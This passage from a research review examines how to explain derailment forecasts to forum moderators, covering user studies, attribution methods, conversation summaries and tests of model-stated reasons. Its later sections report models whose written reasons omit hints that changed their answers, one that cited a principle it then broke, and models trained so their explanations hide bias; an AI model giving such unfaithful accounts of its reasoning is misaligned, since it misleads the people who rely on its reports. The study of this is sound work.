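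The administrator who suggested the summary said a browser plug-in that marked a discussion as getting heated would be worth trusting, but they were less inclined to trust one that recommended blocking somebody.

### What forum users asked for

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) showed CRAFT's forecasts to people taking part in ChangeMyView discussions. Its browser extension, ConvoWizard, added two boxes to the reply form. The first warned the user if the discussion's score was above 0.55. The second scored the draft reply every five seconds and showed whether it would raise or lower the tension. The messages referred to "tension" so that they wouldn't assign blame or tell anyone what to post.

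After a month, 47 users filled in a survey. The paper reports that 61.7% of them found false alarms a common issue, while 34.1% reported missed tension. But the 61.7% includes all 29 people who had met false alarms at least "sometimes", and only 9 of them chose "often" or "very often". Those answers concern the box about draft replies. For the box about the discussion itself, which is closer to what a moderator would see, the figures were 29 and 8.

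The most popular request for improvement was "more transparency", which 23 of the 47 respondents (48.9%) included among their three choices. Catching more of the tense discussions or drafts got 18 votes, and giving fewer false warnings got 17. The survey defined transparency as explanations of why ConvoWizard had marked a discussion or comment as tense, so these users wanted explanations of particular scores rather than general facts about the tool. One of them complained about having to rethink a whole statement without learning why the new version scored better.

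An unstable signal can also lead people to ignore a tool. One user stopped paying much attention to the draft box because it "flipflopped regularly", and suspected they had missed some useful warnings as a result. Fourteen of the 47 said that a trivial change to their draft often or very often changed the result, more than reported any other fault on the list that often. Moderators could have the same problem with a score that jumps after every comment. If the tool doesn't explain a jump, they can't tell whether it reflects something in the discussion or a quirk of the model.

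Without explanations, users guessed how ConvoWizard worked. Some concluded that it reacted to particular words, so one avoided "you". One noticed that discussions about a slur always came up red. Two reported that when a comment quoted someone else's hostile words, the tool treated them as the commenter's own. Nobody tested these theories, but an explanation that marked the quoted passage would have let users check the last one quickly. The guesses also affected what people wrote. One user kept rewording replies until the orange warning disappeared, and later found them too "wishy-washy" to change anyone's mind.

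These users were volunteers interested in civility, and they received a $20 gift card. They were also judging discussions they took part in. Moderators come to a discussion from outside and may need less advice on wording. The survey recorded what people said they wanted, and Chang and colleagues did not give anyone explanations to see whether they helped.

### How much time a flag gets

Moderators often have very little time for each item. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about the moderation queue, a list of posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught. The study involved no forecasts, since these items had already been posted. Most Reddit moderators are volunteers, and 43 of those surveyed spent one to five hours a week on moderation, while 14 spent more than 20. One said a queue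 of up to 150 items takes less than ten minutes, which is about four seconds per item. Another said their team almost always has a backlog.

Harder cases take longer, and over 84% of the moderators at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context before deciding. Most often they read the surrounding conversation to work out a comment's tone or see how an argument grew. They also look up the user's history to tell a single lapse from a habit, though they disagree about how far to look. One checks what the user has done in other communities, while another refuses to punish people for anything they did outside the moderator's own community. Some consult the log of earlier moderation actions, and 58% ask fellow moderators.

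Reddit's newer version of the queue shows the surrounding discussion and the user's history in side panels, yet moderators who used it still left the queue to find the same information. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest that some may not know about the panels or trust them, or may prefer an older version of the site for careful review. Moderators therefore may not use context even when it is on the screen. The survey relied on self-reports and was designed more to collect a range of practices than to measure how common each one is.

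A flag on a civil discussion is likely to be slow to review, because there is no offending comment to judge. The nine volunteers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes on ten discussions, or 78 seconds each, just reading and guessing. At the benchmark's error rates, a community where 5% of discussions derail would get 363 flags per 1,000 discussions, and 38 of them would be correct. Reading all the flagged discussions at that pace would take almost eight hours, which is too long for a volunteer with five hours a week. An explanation therefore has to help the moderator dismiss a false alarm in much less time than it takes to read the discussion.

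### The questions a flag must answer

Only the Wikipedia administrators were moderators looking at forecasts, so evidence from the other studies may not carry over fully.

- Is the discussion still active? Three of the nine administrators asked for its age, and some disputed high scores because they expected no reply.
- What are people arguing about now? Three administrators wanted a summary of the latest part, and the surrounding conversation is what Reddit moderators most often leave their queue to read.
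- What does the tool expect to happen? An administrator who foresaw someone quitting had a different problem to solve from one who foresaw an insult. Reddit moderators have a related complaint about their queue, which labels reports simply as "spam" even though users choose among several reasons.
- Which comment raised the score, and what was it about that comment? Five administrators valued seeing the score and its latest change. Among ConvoWizard's users, 23 of 47 wanted reasons, and the complaints about quoted text show how a reason could expose an error.
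- Is it likely to calm down without help? The volunteers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues raised fewer false alarms than the model, apparently because they could sense this.
- How often are flags like this one wrong in this community? Schluger and colleagues thought the figure might change what administrators would do, and 29 of ConvoWizard's 47 users met false alarms at least sometimes.
- What have moderators already done here? Many look up past actions before deciding. Nearly three-quarters of the Reddit moderators had also found themselves handling the same report as a colleague, so a flag should show whether someone else has taken it on.
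- Who provoked whom? Several administrators wanted to know, but current models can't answer this, and a tool that shows scores beside people's names should tell moderators so.

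## Can a forecast be traced to particular comments or words?

A tool can calculate how much each comment or word added to a forecast's score. The several methods for doing this can give different numbers for the same forecast because each measures something slightly different. None of them shows who caused a quarrel. Published tests have checked whether these numbers reflect what drove the model, but most used models that judge single posts for toxicity or hate speech, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

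### One forecast, three accounts

In an invented example, a discussion opens with a few calm comments, and the model scores it at 0.20. Someone then posts a polite but dismissive comment, A, and the score rises to 0.30. Another person replies with a sharper comment, B, and the score reaches 0.74. The tool's threshold is 0.65, so it raises a flag at B. Some ways of dividing the credit between A and B also need a score for the discussion with B but without A, say 0.50, which the live tool never computed.

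The simplest method is the score change, which compares the score just after a comment with the score just before it:

change(k) = P(derailment | u₁, …, u_k) − P(derailment | u₁, …, u_{k−1})

A gets 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and B gets 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44. The tool already has these scores, so the method needs no extra model runs. Wikipedia administrators could read the changes off the prototype's Conversation View. But the method credits a comment only with the change in the forecast when it was posted. If a remark looks harmless until somebody reacts to it, most of the credit goes to the reaction.

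Deletion starts from the finished text instead. It removes one comment, scores what is left and takes the difference:

deletion(k) = P(derailment | all comments) − P(derailment | all comments except u_k)

B gets 0.44 again, because removing the latest comment brings back the previous score. A gets 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, more than twice as much as before. A moderator might also ask whether the tool would have flagged the discussion without A. Deletion shows that it would not have, since 0.50 is below the threshold.

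The two deletion credits add up to 0.68, but A and B together raised the score by 0.54. A alone adds 0.10 and B alone adds 0.30, for a total of 0.40. The remaining 0.14 appears only when both are present, perhaps because B reads as more hostile after A. Deletion counts that 0.14 twice, once for each comment, while the score change counts it only for B.

Shapley values share it out. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the comments one at a time in every possible order, noting how much each one raises the score when it enters, and taking the average. A adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.24 if it enters after B, so it gets 0.17. B adds 0.30 or 0.44, so it gets 0.37. For a discussion of n comments, the formula is

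φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group of comments that leaves out comment k, |S| is the number of comments in the group, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the comments in S are added before k. These orders are used only in the calculation, and the model always receives the comments in the order people posted them.

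| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Deletion | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

A moderator might skip A after seeing 0.10 beside it, but would probably read it after seeing 0.24. Neither number is a mistake, so a tool that displays either one has to explain what it measures.

Shapley values are the fairest of the three methods but also the slowest. The model would have to score every possible group of comments, which means 1,024 groups for ten comments and more than a million for 20. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of groups. Deletion needs only one extra run of the model per comment, which is manageable for a flagged discussion.

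Deletion can also mislead when two comments have overlapping effects on the score. Suppose either of two rude remarks would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.70, and both together would raise it to 0.74. Deleting either one lowers the score by only 0.04, which makes both look unimportant. The score change as each remark is posted is 0.50 for the first and 0.04 for the second, while Shapley values give each 0.27. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) raises a related problem for explanations written in prose. Several reasons for calling a text toxic can each be important but redundant together, so it is unclear what adding up their importance would mean.

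Removing several comments at once is also a useful check, since Gemma can forecast nearly as well from only the latest comment. For any flag, the tool could delete all earlier comments and rescore the conversation. If the score hardly changes, the flag depends on the latest comment alone, and the moderator can judge that comment without reading the whole thread.

### From comments to words

Even if we know that comment B raised the score, we don't yet know what in B raised it. The same methods work on words, but a long thread has too many words to try every combination.

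LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, gets around this by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one text. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed, and has the model score them all. Then it looks for the weights that best reproduce those scores:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m

In this formula, z₁ is 1 if a copy still contains the first word and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for all m words. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight w₁ is the first word's credit. LIME needs only the model's scores, so it works even if a platform rents the model and can't look inside it. But the formula just adds up the words' weights, so it can't represent a "not" that reverses the meaning of the next word. Because the copies are random, two runs may also give somewhat different highlights.

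Unlike LIME, gradient methods use the model's internal calculations. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the words, so these methods are much faster than LIME.

Plain gradients can understate a word's influence when the score is close to 0 or 1. If the score is computed from the logits of "Yes" and "No", its slope with respect to the difference between them is score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95. A word's gradient can therefore shrink to about a fifth as the score rises from 0.5 to 0.95, even if that word caused the rise.

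Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a blank text, moving towards the real one in small steps and adding up the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the score, x holds the numbers for the real text, x′ holds those for the blank one, and α goes from 0 to 1. A word's credit is the sum of the results for all its numbers. Like Shapley values, the credits add up to a fixed total, here the real text's score minus the blank text's. The credits depend on the choice of blank text, and the points between the blank and real texts don't correspond to anything a person could write.

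*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) applied Shapley values and integrated gradients to the same RoBERTa model, which was trained on news-site comments to detect toxicity. The Shapley values concentrated on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread the credit more widely. For one comment that the model correctly classified as harmless with 99.7% confidence, integrated gradients gave the most credit to "away", "war" and "to". A moderator could do very little with that explanation, even if it accurately describes the model.

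Their false positives are more relevant to spotting a wrong flag. One was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton "looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". In cases like this, most of the credit tended to go to a single charged word, whereas in correct detections several words shared it. A highlight on one word might therefore be a reason for suspicion. But Dhara and Sheth chose their examples by hand and didn't measure how often the pattern holds, and forecasts may behave differently from detections.

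### Why attention is a doubtful guide

Transformers also compute attention weights, which are tempting to show moderators as a ready-made explanation of which words the model used. In each layer, the model updates its representation of every word by mixing in information from the other words. The attention weights set the proportions of the mix, and for each word they add up to 1.

There are several reasons not to use attention weights to explain a forecast. A standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, so someone has to choose which of the 144 to show. After the first layer, the position of a word such as "sources" already holds information from its neighbours, so a high weight there may have little to do with the word itself. Attention weights also don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score, so a friendly word that lowers it can get as much weight as an insult.

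Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 work on attention among the evidence that explanations may not reflect how a model decides. It also cites experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to give sensitive words little importance, which hid biased predictions from anyone inspecting the explanations. Many researchers still use attention because it takes little computation and tends to look sensible.

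Some researchers train the model so that its attention falls on the words people marked as hateful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested this training at varying strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.019 without it to 0.572 at the strongest setting. This makes the explanation much more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, because the model's attention can fall on the words people chose while its output still depends partly on something else.

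### Testing the highlights

Two common tests of faithfulness come down to deleting words and rescoring. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its answer for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If the highlights are faithful, confidence should fall a lot when the highlighted words are removed and hardly at all when only those words remain, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The tests also work on whole comments. In the invented discussion, if the tool highlights only B and the calm opening stays in place throughout, comprehensiveness is 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44 and sufficiency is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. B therefore matters a great deal but doesn't fully account for the score.

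The attention-trained model in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* reached a comprehensiveness of 0.417, competitive with other attention-based methods but behind a hate speech model explained with LIME. Its sufficiency was below zero, meaning that the model was more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the full text. This is awkward for a moderator, because the highlight leaves out the context that might excuse a comment.

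The highlights that best match the words people mark aren't always the most faithful to the model. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of a hate speech model on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts in which three people marked the words behind each judgment. The version whose highlights overlapped most with the human ones scored 0.557 on overlap and 0.380 on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. The version with the best comprehensiveness, 0.479, had an overlap of only 0.141, the second lowest of the ten. On a smaller set of Portuguese comments about politicians, one version was best on both measures.

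Human highlights are an imperfect standard too, because people disagree about which words matter. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people who marked the HateXplain posts scored 0.49, and two experts who marked the Portuguese comments scored 0.62. A moderator who disagrees with a model's highlight may therefore disagree just as much with other people's.

The words identified as important depend heavily on the method used to find them. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared attention, integrated gradients, a simpler gradient method and LIME, again on HateXplain. Attention matched the human highlights best. Removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered the model's confidence the most, by up to 0.74. When ranking the words of the same post, attention and the simpler gradient method had a rank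 correlation of about 0.45, which means they agreed on which of two words mattered more roughly 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. LIME's rankings were almost unrelated to the others, perhaps partly because LIME works with whole words while the other methods split words into pieces.

LIME did well on deletion in the 2025 study and comparatively badly in the 2026 experiment. The 2026 experiment trained a separate variant of the model with each method, so some of the difference may lie in the models rather than in the explanations. Either way, people who run a forecasting tool can't assume that a method from the literature will be faithful for their model.

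An explanation method can itself be biased towards certain words or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested explanation methods in a controlled setting where the model should not have learned to link any particular word or position with an answer, so any consistent preference must come from the method. This would be a problem for forecasts, because a method that favours the end of a text would keep pointing to the latest comment.

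Explanations can still reveal bias, a kind of error that moderators care about. Wang and colleagues swapped identity words in posts, such as one religion for another, and measured how much the hate speech model's answer changed. They then checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave those words more weight in the posts where the answer changed most. Deletion worked best for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, the best variants were gradient-based ones that measured the size of a word's effect but not its direction. A variant's faithfulness didn't determine how well it exposed bias. The explanations were also unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models, so they are more useful for questioning a single flag than for deciding which tool to buy.

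These results apply to models that answer straight away. Wang and colleagues excluded models that reason in writing first, because word credits for those models go mostly to their own reasoning instead of the post. A forecasting tool built on such a model would need another kind of explanation.

### What a highlighted comment does not show

Credit describes the model, not the people, so B's larger credit under all three methods doesn't mean that its author is at fault.

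Another problem with deletion is that it leaves a discussion that never took place. In the Belgian quarrel, the second editor's sarcastic reply, which begins "Yes it's not ridiculous at all to claim", answers the first editor's objection just before it. Without that objection, the second editor posts twice in a row and appears to be arguing with nobody. The model's training data probably contains few discussions like that, so part of any change in the score may come from the oddness of the text.

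The result also doesn't predict what would have happened if the first editor had kept quiet, because the second editor would then have written something else, or nothing. Replacing the deleted comment with a neutral one makes the text more natural, but the credit then depends on which neutral comment the tool uses. Removing everything after a given comment is safer, because the remaining text is the discussion as it actually stood at that point. The score change removes only the ending, which is a good reason to show it despite its bias towards the latest comment.

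Highlighting single words leaves out even more. If a tool highlighted "ridiculous" in the Belgian reply, a moderator might assume that one editor had called the other ridiculous. The word is hostile only because the sentence is sarcastic, which the highlight can't show. Similarly, the first editor's two requests for sources are each ordinary, and the tension comes from having to ask again. Highlighting the word "source" would help only if the highlight linked the two comments.

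CRAFT's forecasts depend partly on the order of comments. Shuffling the comments removed a fifth of its flags on Wikipedia and 12% of those on ChangeMyView. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained and tested the model on shuffled discussions, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.5% on ChangeMyView and from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia. Scores that credit each comment separately can't show the effect of order. A tool could measure it by shuffling the earlier comments and reporting how often the conversation is still flagged.

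### Similar verdicts from different cues

A model can reach much the same verdicts as people while relying on different evidence. *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, 2026) reports this for a system that spots "derailment". The paper uses the word differently, to mean a message that tries to force a discussion from one topic onto another, which even a polite reply can do.

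*Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse* (2025) uses 1,684 pairs of comments on 50 YouTube videos. Annotators rated how far each reply strayed from the topic of the comment before it, from 1 (fully on topic) to 5 (fully derailed). They also marked which of 25 strategies the reply used, such as irony, agreement or a red herring (an unrelated issue that distracts from the original one). In *AI is making disinformation harder to spot*, an article for general readers, Roberts and Krykoniuk report that 65% of the derailing replies contained a leap in logic and 36% a red herring. Only 20% contained a personal attack, so most derailing replies would not count as derailment in the sense that forecasting models use.

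The system asks a language model to write several reasonable replies to a comment and compares them with the real one. If the real reply is very different, the system treats it as a sign of derailment. It correctly identified derailing comments about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as systems that rely on the sentiment of individual words. Its performance came close to the level of agreement among the human annotators. But Krykoniuk and colleagues found that it used different cues than the annotators did, which led to some bias.

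If a tool told a moderator that a reply was a red herring, that could be the wrong explanation of the system's result, even though an annotator might well agree with the label. Showing the generated replies next to the real one would be more accurate, because the system works by comparing them. The moderator could then notice when the real reply was a joke, or a fair point missing from the generated replies.

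## Can a written summary or a model's stated reasons explain a forecast?

A written text explains a score only if the score depended on it. A tool can ensure this by having a model summarise the discussion and computing the score from the summary alone, although the summary may misdescribe the discussion. Reasons that a model writes after or alongside its forecast may not have influenced it. In tests on other tasks, language models' stated reasons often omit things that demonstrably changed their answers.

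### Summarising how people interact

Three of the nine Wikipedia administrators wanted to know how a discussion had ended up, and an ordinary summary would mostly repeat the arguments. *How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) proposes summarising a conversation's dynamics instead, meaning how people treat each other and how that changes. In one example, a ChangeMyView discussion about regulating capitalism, the ordinary summary covers who thinks profit trumps ethics and who thinks unchecked capitalism can't last. The dynamics summary describes one user answering a question sincerely and another rudely dismissing the answer. The first user turns sarcastic, then apologises, and the two carry on calmly.

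Such summaries are hard to write. When a single annotator read a discussion and summarised it, they kept leaving out things they took for granted. Hua and colleagues therefore had one annotator read the discussion and draft notes, while a second wrote the summary without seeing the discussion, asking questions such as whether a comment was overtly rude or just blunt. The 50 summaries took about 140 hours of work and average 71 words, compared with 940 for the discussions.

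The researchers then turned this procedure into instructions for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and tested whether its summaries help with forecasting. They used 100 ChangeMyView discussions, half of which derailed. They removed any attack from each discussion, and then the last three remaining comments. GPT-3.5 forecast the outcome from either the shortened transcript or a summary of it. Twenty university students did the same for 20 of the discussions, some reading only transcripts and others only summaries.

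| Forecast from | Model's accuracy | Students' accuracy | Students' confidence (1 to 5) | Students' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60.0% | 60% | 3.5 | 132 s |
| Model-written dynamics summary | 67.3% | 59% | 3.6 | 45 s |
| Human-written dynamics summary | not reported | 62% | 4.0 | 31 s |

With ordinary summaries, the model's accuracy was only 58.3%, so its gain doesn't come simply from having less to read. At the students' speeds, reviewing the 363 flags in the earlier example would take about four and a half hours from the model's summaries, compared with more than 13 from transcripts. But the students were right only about 60% of the time, where guessing gets 50%, and the summaries did not make them better at telling false alarms from real ones. The human-written summaries also made them more confident, with almost no change in accuracy.

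The model's summaries were weaker on the details that matter most to a moderator. Of the summaries used in the student experiment, all of the human-written ones mentioned tone and 75% mentioned a change in tone, compared with 75% and 50% of the model's. GPT-3.5's summary of the capitalism discussion leaves out the apology and ends by calling the tone argumentative but civil. A moderator reading it would not learn that the two users had made up, which is the best reason to dismiss a flag. Newer models would probably do better, but Hua and colleagues still want users to be told which mistakes the summaries tend to make.

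### Two later designs

People in a quarrel often react more to what a comment implies than to what it states. In *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Summarizing Conversation Dynamics*, Fu and Ollagnier (2026) have GPT-4.1 annotate each comment before a second model, Qwen, writes the summary. The annotations list what the comment implies, pick out the most important implication and record whether the reply agrees with it. In one of their examples, a student in Germany asks for help with five months of insurance bills and eventually loses their temper. Someone had replied, "Then you were obliged to have insurance," and an annotation might note that this implies the bills are the student's own fault.

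They tested this on 49 Reddit conversations, forecasting after every comment. Guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 50. The forecasts scored 43.1 when Qwen summarised the comments alone, 47.5 with the instructions from Hua and colleagues, and 54.0 with annotations, a large improvement but still close to guessing. On the 100 discussions that Hua and colleagues used, the gain over their method was about two points averaged over all comments, with no gain at the last comment.

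Fu and Ollagnier also failed to reproduce the 67.3%. They got 62.0% with the same instructions, but without the worked examples that Hua and colleagues had given the forecasting model. That is close to the 60.0% from transcripts, which weakens the case that summaries improve forecasts. Annotations also add a source of error, because the summary may include in the quarrel something that nobody meant.

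In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) adapted the summaries to GitHub, where programmers discuss bugs and changes to software. They use "derailment" differently, to mean the comment at which a thread stops being productive. They forecast the first toxic comment, which comes a median of three comments later. Their first prompt takes a language model through seven steps, including identifying each person's intentions, shifts in tone and what set off the tension, and ends by asking for a short summary with no technical content. The second prompt contains only that summary and asks for the probability that the thread will become toxic.

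On 159 toxic threads and 207 civil ones, Qwen 2.5 reached a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 86.2% at a threshold of 0.3. It flagged 8 of the civil threads, a false alarm rate of about 4%, compared with about 34% for Gemma on ChangeMyView. But Qwen's test was easier, because the researchers left out 34 threads that turned toxic without warning and took the civil threads from the ordinary traffic of the same projects, so few were likely to be heated. They also scored each toxic thread once, just before the toxic comment, whereas a live tool would score it after every comment. Recall depended heavily on the threshold, falling to 47.8% at 0.5.

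On 308 threads that another team had collected, 65 of them toxic, precision was 75.3% and recall 84.6%, which implies a false alarm rate of about 7%. If that rate held in a community where 5% of discussions go wrong, a little over a third of the flags would be right, well above the 10% for Gemma. Nobody has yet shown that the rate holds when the tool runs after every comment.

### Before the forecast or after it

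Whether a text can explain a score depends on when the model writes it and what the model sees when it forecasts. Call the discussion x, the text z and the forecast y, and let p(z | x) be the probability that the model produces z when given x. There are three common designs:

summary only: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | z)

reasoning first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

reasons afterwards: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

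The formulas for reasoning first and reasons afterwards come from Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The summary-only formula describes the GitHub system, in which the forecasting step receives the summary but not the discussion, so anything in the discussion that affects the score has to pass through the summary. If the model reasons first and then forecasts with the discussion still in its input, the score can also depend on something the reasoning leaves out. Fu and Ollagnier's description allows for this, since the forecasting step can use the comments as well as the summary.

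In an invented example, Ana writes on a town forum that the library should close on Sundays because hardly anyone goes. Ben asks how she knows, and she points to the visitor figures on the council's website. Ben replies, "Right, because the council never gets a number wrong."

Suppose that in the summary-only design, the model writes that Ana gave evidence when asked and that Ben then accused the council of lying and became hostile. The second step scores this summary at 0.70, and the tool flags the discussion. The summary exaggerates, but the score is based on it. A moderator who compares the summary with Ben's reply can see that he made a mild joke, not an accusation, and can dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

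Suppose the model scores the discussion itself at 0.70, then writes as its reason that Ben answered evidence with sarcasm. That is true, but the score would have been 0.68 without Ben's reply. It is high mainly because many discussions about councils in the training data went badly. The moderator reads the reply, agrees that it is sarcastic and accepts the flag. The moderator can't find the error by comparing the reason with the discussion, because the reason describes the discussion correctly and is wrong only about what produced the score.

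Forecasting models like Gemma fall into this second case, since their score comes from the first word of the answer.

Even when the model really used a summary, the summary doesn't show which part of it raised the forecast score. Imran and colleagues removed single steps from their summarising prompt to see which mattered. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.901 to 0.831 without the step on tone and to 0.842 without the step on what set off the tension. Those results cover all the threads together. To explain a single flag, a tool could delete one sentence of the summary at a time and rescore the rest.

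The summary also doesn't show how the first model arrived at it. One example summary ends, "The tone escalates, with limited signs of resolution." That is nearly a forecast in itself, so most of the judgement happens while the first model is writing, and little is left for the second step.

The errors in the GitHub study came from both steps. Of the eight false alarms, three came from summaries that overstated the tension. In one of these threads, people were calmly discussing repair turrets in a game, but the summary described the conversation as turning confrontational. In three other false alarms, the summary was accurate but the second step judged it too harshly. Of the 22 toxic threads that the system missed, 10 had signs of frustration that it overlooked or underrated. Moderators can catch a wrong summary by reading the discussion, and a harsh score by reading the summary. They can't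 catch the misses, because those threads are never flagged.

### Do models state their real reasons?

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer by adding a hint to a question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a line that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly changed its answer, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

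Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the criteria looser. Classifying the same cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

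A moderator is more likely to see a short reason beside the flag than the full reasoning. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Showing moderators the full trace would recover some of what the final answers leave out, but the median trace ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the model, and many traces would take longer to read than the discussion.

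The models' stated reasons mentioned some kinds of hint more often than others. They mentioned a hint framed as coming from a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before in 35.5%. This is a bad sign for moderation, where improper influences are likely to be social, such as a participant's reputation or way of writing. An operator could run a similar test by adding a line to a discussion that says one participant has had warnings before. If the score jumps and the stated reasons don't mention the warnings, the reasons are incomplete.

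Stated reasons can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected the answers and reasons. Other models then predicted the answers to slightly changed questions, with and without seeing the reasons. The measure is

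gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasons and 77% with them, the gain is the share of errors removed, 0.07/0.30, or 23%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. Reasons written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

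But depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although someone who had read the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive straight on again.

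These results are compatible with Young's. The reasons help on average, so they could give a moderator a rough idea of how a tool behaves over many flags. But a moderator deciding on one flag needs to know whether its reason is among the misleading 5% to 15%, and can't tell that from the reason's text.

Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that real introspection is unlikely because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for such explanations, and that just asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. Adding a request for reasons before each forecast would therefore mean measuring a tool's error rates again. Sun found that training a model to do better on one test of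 faithful reasoning did not reliably improve its results on others, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model would pass the rest.

None of these tests involved online discussions, but one study examined a closer subject, explanations of toxicity. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* had four models judge single texts and list their reasons, then asked them whether each reason would be enough by itself. Any one genuine violation should be enough to call a text toxic. The models' first explanations looked plausible, but their later answers were often inconsistent with the reasons they had given. A moderator who asks a chatbot-style tool to defend a flag may therefore get an answer that conflicts with its first explanation.

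### Showing the simulated replies

A tool that simulates the next replies before deciding whether to flag or wait could show those replies to the moderator. In the system by Kim and colleagues, the simulated replies help determine the decision, so showing them with their scores would faithfully explain that step. It wouldn't explain why the earlier score was high enough for the system to start simulating.

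The split between calm and tense replies also helps a moderator judge a flag. The system flags a discussion only if at least three of the ten replies are tense, so a moderator who sees exactly three knows that the system almost didn't flag it, and could reasonably wait for another comment. Moderators would see the calm replies in unflagged discussions only if the tool listed those discussions too.

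Kim and colleagues print all ten simulated replies for the thread about God, in which one user tells another that their comment contributes nothing. One reply asks, "How does mine not?" Another calls the criticism "weirdly confrontational", and several argue about theology. Only one, which insults somebody, kept the score above the threshold. A moderator could notice that the system had counted the "weirdly confrontational" reply as calm, with a score of 0.50, and might disagree. They could also check whether the replies answer the latest comment and sound like the people in the thread.

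The simulated replies can be too polite. Zhang and colleagues found that language models rarely write offensive comments without extra training, because of their built-in safety mechanisms. They therefore trained Mistral 7B on real discussions before using it to simulate how a conversation would continue. Kim and colleagues likewise trained their simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, on ChangeMyView discussions. Zhang and colleagues' system generates five continuations, classifies each one and uses the majority label as its forecast. A moderator could therefore read the continuations that produced the forecast, such as the three in the majority when the split is three to two.

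Studies of simulated social media have found that models can write comments that are less toxic or more toxic than real ones. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with Voat, a Reddit-like site. Simulated comments had a lower average toxicity score than real ones (0.161 against 0.189), and toxicity did not build up as threads got deeper. Such a simulator would make quarrels look safer than they are, so the tool would wait when it should flag. But in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models given samples of real users' tweets to imitate often wrote replies more toxic than the samples, especially the larger models. A simulator like that would cause false alarms.

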